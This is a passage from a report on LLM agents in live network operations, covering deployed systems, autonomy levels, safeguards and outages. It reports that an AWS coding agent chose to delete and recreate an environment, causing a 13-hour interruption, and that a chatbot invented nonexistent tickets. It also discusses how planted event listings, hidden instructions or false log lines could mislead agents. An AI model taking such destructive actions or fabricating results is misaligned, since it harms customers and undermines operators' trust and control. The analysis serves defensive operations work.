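Keeping the text separate also lets the company delete a customer's data without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the hash. However, the investigator can then no longer read that evidence. If an agent has copied part of the evidence into its memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original for as long as the copy exists, so the company may have to delete both.

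## Reports from live networks and infrastructure

Companies rarely publish their audit records, so outsiders learn about agents in live networks mostly from company papers and announcements, and from journalists when something breaks. Both sources are selective. Companies choose which successes to announce, and many incidents become public only if customers notice them or an employee talks to the press. These reports therefore can't show how often agents fail.

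There may also be fewer such agents than the announcements suggest. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) introduces a September panel on why an industry index found so few genuinely agentic systems in production. The speakers came from Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, Red Hat and Wind River.

### Three ways to connect a language model to a network

Zhang and colleagues sort these systems by the point at which the language model's work ends:

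- An operator-facing assistant searches records, suggests causes or drafts changes, and people decide what to do.
- A tool-using workflow agent carries out a procedure of several steps with tools the company has approved.
- In controller-centred execution, the model turns a request into goals or limits, and conventional software works out the change and applies it.

During the flood against 203.0.113.7, an assistant would draft the filter for the operator. A workflow agent would also run the simulation and call `drop_udp_flood` once it had approval. In a controller-centred design, the model might output the requirement that web traffic to the server keep working, and a controller would choose the filters.

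Most controller-centred systems that use a language model are still benchmarks or research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues also class Matryoshka as controller-centred. It is a compiler that turns data-centre designs into switch configurations at production scale. Its authority comes from explicit models and validation, so it provides little evidence about language models in live networks.

The other two patterns have better-documented examples. BiAn helps engineers at Alibaba Cloud find faulty network devices. The chatbot in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* served ShowNet, a large temporary network at a trade fair in Tokyo. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework used at Meta. Geelen, writing for Deutsche Telekom, presents RAN Guardian, which adjusts the company's mobile network. *Autonomous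 Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network devices at a major cloud provider. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group but doesn't name the provider.

| System | What it reads | What it may change | Who approves | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiAn (assistant) | monitoring data | nothing | engineers decide what to do | ranked list of suspect devices, with explanations |
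| ShowNet chatbot (assistant) | design documents, tickets, output of router commands | nothing | engineers make every change | 68.1% of rated answers positive |
| Confucius (workflow agent) | stored knowledge, output of management tools | the network, through existing procedures | validation software checks critical operations | two years in operation, over 60 applications |
| RAN Guardian (workflow agent) | event listings, social media, network measurements | resources and settings at mobile sites | nobody, for actions it triggers autonomously | over 100 actions in its first month |
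| Malik's agents (workflow agents) | incident reports, network layout, device state | devices within an assigned area | a person at low autonomy levels, nobody for approved categories | over 90% of well-understood faults resolved |

RAN Guardian and Malik's agents fit the second pattern only loosely. Zhang and colleagues describe workflow agents that leave approval of changes to people or existing systems, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support giving agents end-to-end authority over a live network.

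### Assistants that only read

ShowNet had about 700 devices in 2025 and provided internet access to the fair's exhibitors and visitors. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, reached 69 of the devices through an MCP tool server. This server accepts any command the model writes. It can also change configurations, but the researchers disabled configuration changes because they feared disrupting the network.

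Of 1,427 commands, 213 (14.9%) failed because of wrong syntax. With read-only access, these errors mainly wasted time. If the server had allowed changes, the greater danger would have been commands that the routers accepted but that did the wrong thing.

The retrieval store held the current design documents and operating guide, along with configuration files for 166 devices from the previous year's network. Old configurations are useful as examples, but a filtering agent that treated them as current could protect an address that now belongs to another customer. The store should therefore label each file with the network and year it describes.

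The chatbot also invented information. When a participant asked for the tickets assigned to an organisation, none of the tickets in the answer existed, although the model had a tool for reading the ticket system. The researchers couldn't find the cause. Ordinary software could catch this kind of error by looking up every ticket number before displaying the answer.

Engineers' ratings were positive for 77% of the evaluated answers about device status, but for only 58.7% of those about troubleshooting. Suppliers' specialists were the least satisfied, at 43.8%, possibly because they had received slides instead of an explanation of what the chatbot could do. But they gave only 32 ratings, and participants overall rated fewer than one answer in ten.

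Meta (2026) reports a larger benefit from agents that investigate incidents across its infrastructure, not just its networks. The agents follow workflows, based on senior engineers' methods, that specify which signals to check, in what order, and how to interpret them. The time from detecting a problem to containing it fell by 60%. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents blamed the wrong cause, which matters if engineers act on the diagnosis without checking it.

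### Confucius at Meta

Confucius represents each management task as a graph of steps with no loops. A planned workflow therefore has a definite end, although a program could still start the same workflow repeatedly. The steps call Meta's existing management tools, so the model doesn't need to invent a procedure for each request.

In Confucius, a workflow must pass verification before it makes a change that could affect the network. Confucius also has its own regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. These tests matter for agents because a new model or prompt can change the result of a task even if the network tools stay the same.

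The 60 applications show that teams at Meta find the framework useful. The total is weaker evidence that the framework is safe, because an application that searches documents counts the same as one that changes routers.

### RAN Guardian at Deutsche Telekom

RAN Guardian prepares the radio access network (the antennas and radio equipment that phones connect to) for large public events. It consists of several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5. One searches online directories and social media for events and estimates their size and location. Another checks whether nearby antennas have enough capacity and monitors them. A third reallocates resources or adjusts settings, then records what it did.

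This design lets strangers write part of the agents' input, since anyone can advertise an event. According to Geelen, an agent automatically verifies what it finds, but that check could fail if an attacker planted the same false event on several websites.

Live measurements offer better protection, because an invented parade produces no phone traffic. If the third agent acts only when measurements show high load, a false listing would waste some monitoring but wouldn't change the network. The company would still have to stop instructions hidden in a listing from reaching the agent that makes changes.

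Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 actions at Christmas markets in the month after its launch in November 2025. During the 2026 Carnival season, it identified about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites. It adjusted only the five sites that reached peak load, fewer than 1% of those it had checked, which is encouraging for an agent that acts without approval.

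Deutsche Telekom also says that managing a major event now takes about a minute instead of hours. Its announcements report activity and speed, but not how many of the adjustments improved service or had to be reversed by engineers. A comparison with similar events that engineers handled themselves would be more informative.

Deutsche Telekom plans to extend the approach with a system called MINDR, which also covers the transport network that connects sites and the core network that manages connections. A mistake there could affect far more customers than a wrong setting at one mobile site. MINDR's agents are meant to coordinate through A2A, so the company will also have to secure the boundary between agents. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company intends to keep human approval for critical changes.

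### Agents that repair devices on their own

Malik's system comes closest to the closed loop that Bilal and colleagues found in none of the systems they surveyed. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. A planning agent chooses a repair and defines when to stop. An execution agent saves the device's state and applies the repair, and a verification agent watches the result for a set period. If the repair fails, the system restores the saved state.

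The agents' authority depends on the type of incident:

| Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | suggest actions that a person carries out |
| 1 | act after a person approves |
| 2 | act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards |
| 3 | act without any person for approved types of incident |
| 4 | also revise their own procedures |

To move up a level, the agents must perform well for a minimum period, as measured by their success rate, speed, unnecessary actions, rollbacks, and how often people overrule them. The agents lose authority for a category if failures in it exceed a limit. If failures rise in every category, the system can return to only giving advice.

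None of these measures tests resistance to attack, so a planted log line could mislead even agents that have reached level 3. Malik's other safeguards would still limit the damage. Before each repair, the system checks which customers depend on the device, whether other equipment can take over, and whether work elsewhere adds to the risk. It blocks any action above a set limit and refers it to a person.

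Malik requires several separate model calls to agree on critical decisions. This can catch random mistakes, but not errors caused by a false log line that every call reads. Every plan must also pass deterministic safety checks, which don't depend on whether the calls agree.

The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person, about a hundred times faster than engineers had. They made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. These percentages are hard to interpret because Malik doesn't give the number of incidents. If the agents handled 10,000, there could have been almost 500 unnecessary repairs without visible harm, which would be some evidence that the safeguards work. If they handled 100, there were at most four such repairs, which is too few to show much.

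The system also writes procedures based on observing engineers, and updates them with the results of its own repairs. Suppose restarting a router hides a fault for a week. If the verification agent monitors the router for only an hour, it records a success, and the restart could become the standard remedy. Malik has new procedures tested against past incidents, but the test would catch this problem only if the records were long enough to show the fault returning.

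### What the industry said about trust in autumn 2026

TM Forum grades network automation from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), a report from NGMN, an alliance of mobile network companies, puts current automation at level 2 or 3. It calls on standards bodies, suppliers and network companies to agree on interfaces and ways of establishing trust.

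According to TM Forum, one practical reason many deployments stall at level 3 is that agents from different suppliers can't reliably coordinate their work or follow a network company's own processes. Common message formats would help with this, but they wouldn't protect against harmful requests sent in the correct format.

Some companies report higher levels. China Mobile says its network operations centre has reached level 4, but this is its own assessment, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog points out. The blog also describes a closed loop at Vivo, Telefónica's Brazilian business, that combines detection, diagnosis, repair and verification. Telefónica hasn't said how much money the loop saves.

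Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that by the end of September, TM Forum was urging network companies to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy a company can safely grant an agent if it can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Pearce connects this concern to recent incidents outside telecoms, such as an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request failed.

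TM Forum has begun to work on such proof. In June it demonstrated a project that admits agents to a "zero-trust" environment, which grants no access merely because a request comes from inside the network. TM Forum says the project gives companies control over agents while they run and a reliable record of their actions. TM Forum is also developing a certification for trustworthy AI governance with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. A certificate would be most useful to a network company if the assessors read the written procedures and also tried to get harmful changes past the checks.

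Individual companies' plans can be more modest than the industry's. In *Telia’s path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks*, Pearce (2026) asked Marton Sabli of the Nordic network company Telia how it prevents conflicts between agents. Sabli replied that Telia was at the beginning and had started with simple agents. A company with a few single-task agents can largely avoid such conflicts.

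### Kiro and the AWS interruption of December 2025

The best-documented production incidents involving agents come from Amazon's cloud and retail systems. They are only indirect evidence about network management, though the permissions and approvals involved are similar.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters in The Standard. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter and reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

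Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and only in one region. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. The Decoder reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

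The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible. If the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to delete the environment, and the excessive permissions that Amazon describes allowed it to do so. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The boundary between the agent and the system it managed failed, and the missing control was authorisation.

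Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but they are more dangerous with an agent. An agent may use a permission that nobody expected it to need, whereas a conventional script performs only the steps its author wrote. If `filter-agent-7` worked under an engineer's account, it might try to fix a problem with one filter by deleting and rebuilding the whole access list, which would leave the server unprotected until the rebuild finished.

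Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which adds a check at the boundary with human operators. A reviewer who approves access for an agent still doesn't know what the agent will do with it, so the most destructive operations need separate approval.

### Bad advice from an outdated wiki

Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. An internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune also cited a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

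Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake have a wider impact than it should have.

By Amazon's account, errors passed three boundaries. The retrieval store supplied outdated information, the engineer accepted the resulting advice, and the production systems didn't limit the effects of the change. No attacker was involved, and an integrity check wouldn't have caught a page that was only out of date.

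Read-only access for the tool couldn't have prevented this, because its advice reached production through an engineer who had permission to act on it.

Press reports and Amazon also disagree about the company's response. According to Fortune (2026), a senior vice president planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Outsiders can't settle such disputes without the internal records. The deletion of the reference to AI illustrates how published incident histories can depend on what a company names as the cause.

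### Two outages in 2021 without an LLM agent

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected its data centres from one another and from the internet. By the company's account, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links the data centres. The command instead took down every backbone connection. Facebook had an audit tool that should have blocked the command, but it failed to do so because of a bug.

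The people involved at Facebook had the authority to run the command, so authentication and authorisation gave no protection. Validation should have stopped it, but Facebook's only validation program was faulty. Because even a deterministic check can be wrong, a network company should test its checks with changes they ought to reject, and limit how much of the network any single command can affect.

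An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's domain name system servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. This makes sense when one location has a fault, but the whole backbone was down, so all of them withdrew. Computers elsewhere on the internet could no longer look up Facebook's addresses, even though the servers were still running.

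During the outage, which lasted about six hours, Facebook's engineers lost their usual remote access and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where physical security against intruders slowed the repair. Once the backbone was working again, engineers restored services gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new failures.

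A network agent with permission to change the backbone could cause the same damage with one approved command. It might then be unable to help, since it would have lost its telemetry, its tools and perhaps its connection to the language model. A confirmed commit could undo some such configuration changes. For other failures, the company needs a separate management network and staff who can work without the agent.

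Amazon had a related failure two months later, on 7 December 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off unexpected behaviour in many systems. The resulting surge of traffic kept customers from some cloud services. It also took Amazon's internal monitoring offline, which prolonged the outage, according to an analyst at the research firm Forrester. An NMS that stops automatic changes when measurements look bad must therefore also stop them when measurements are missing.
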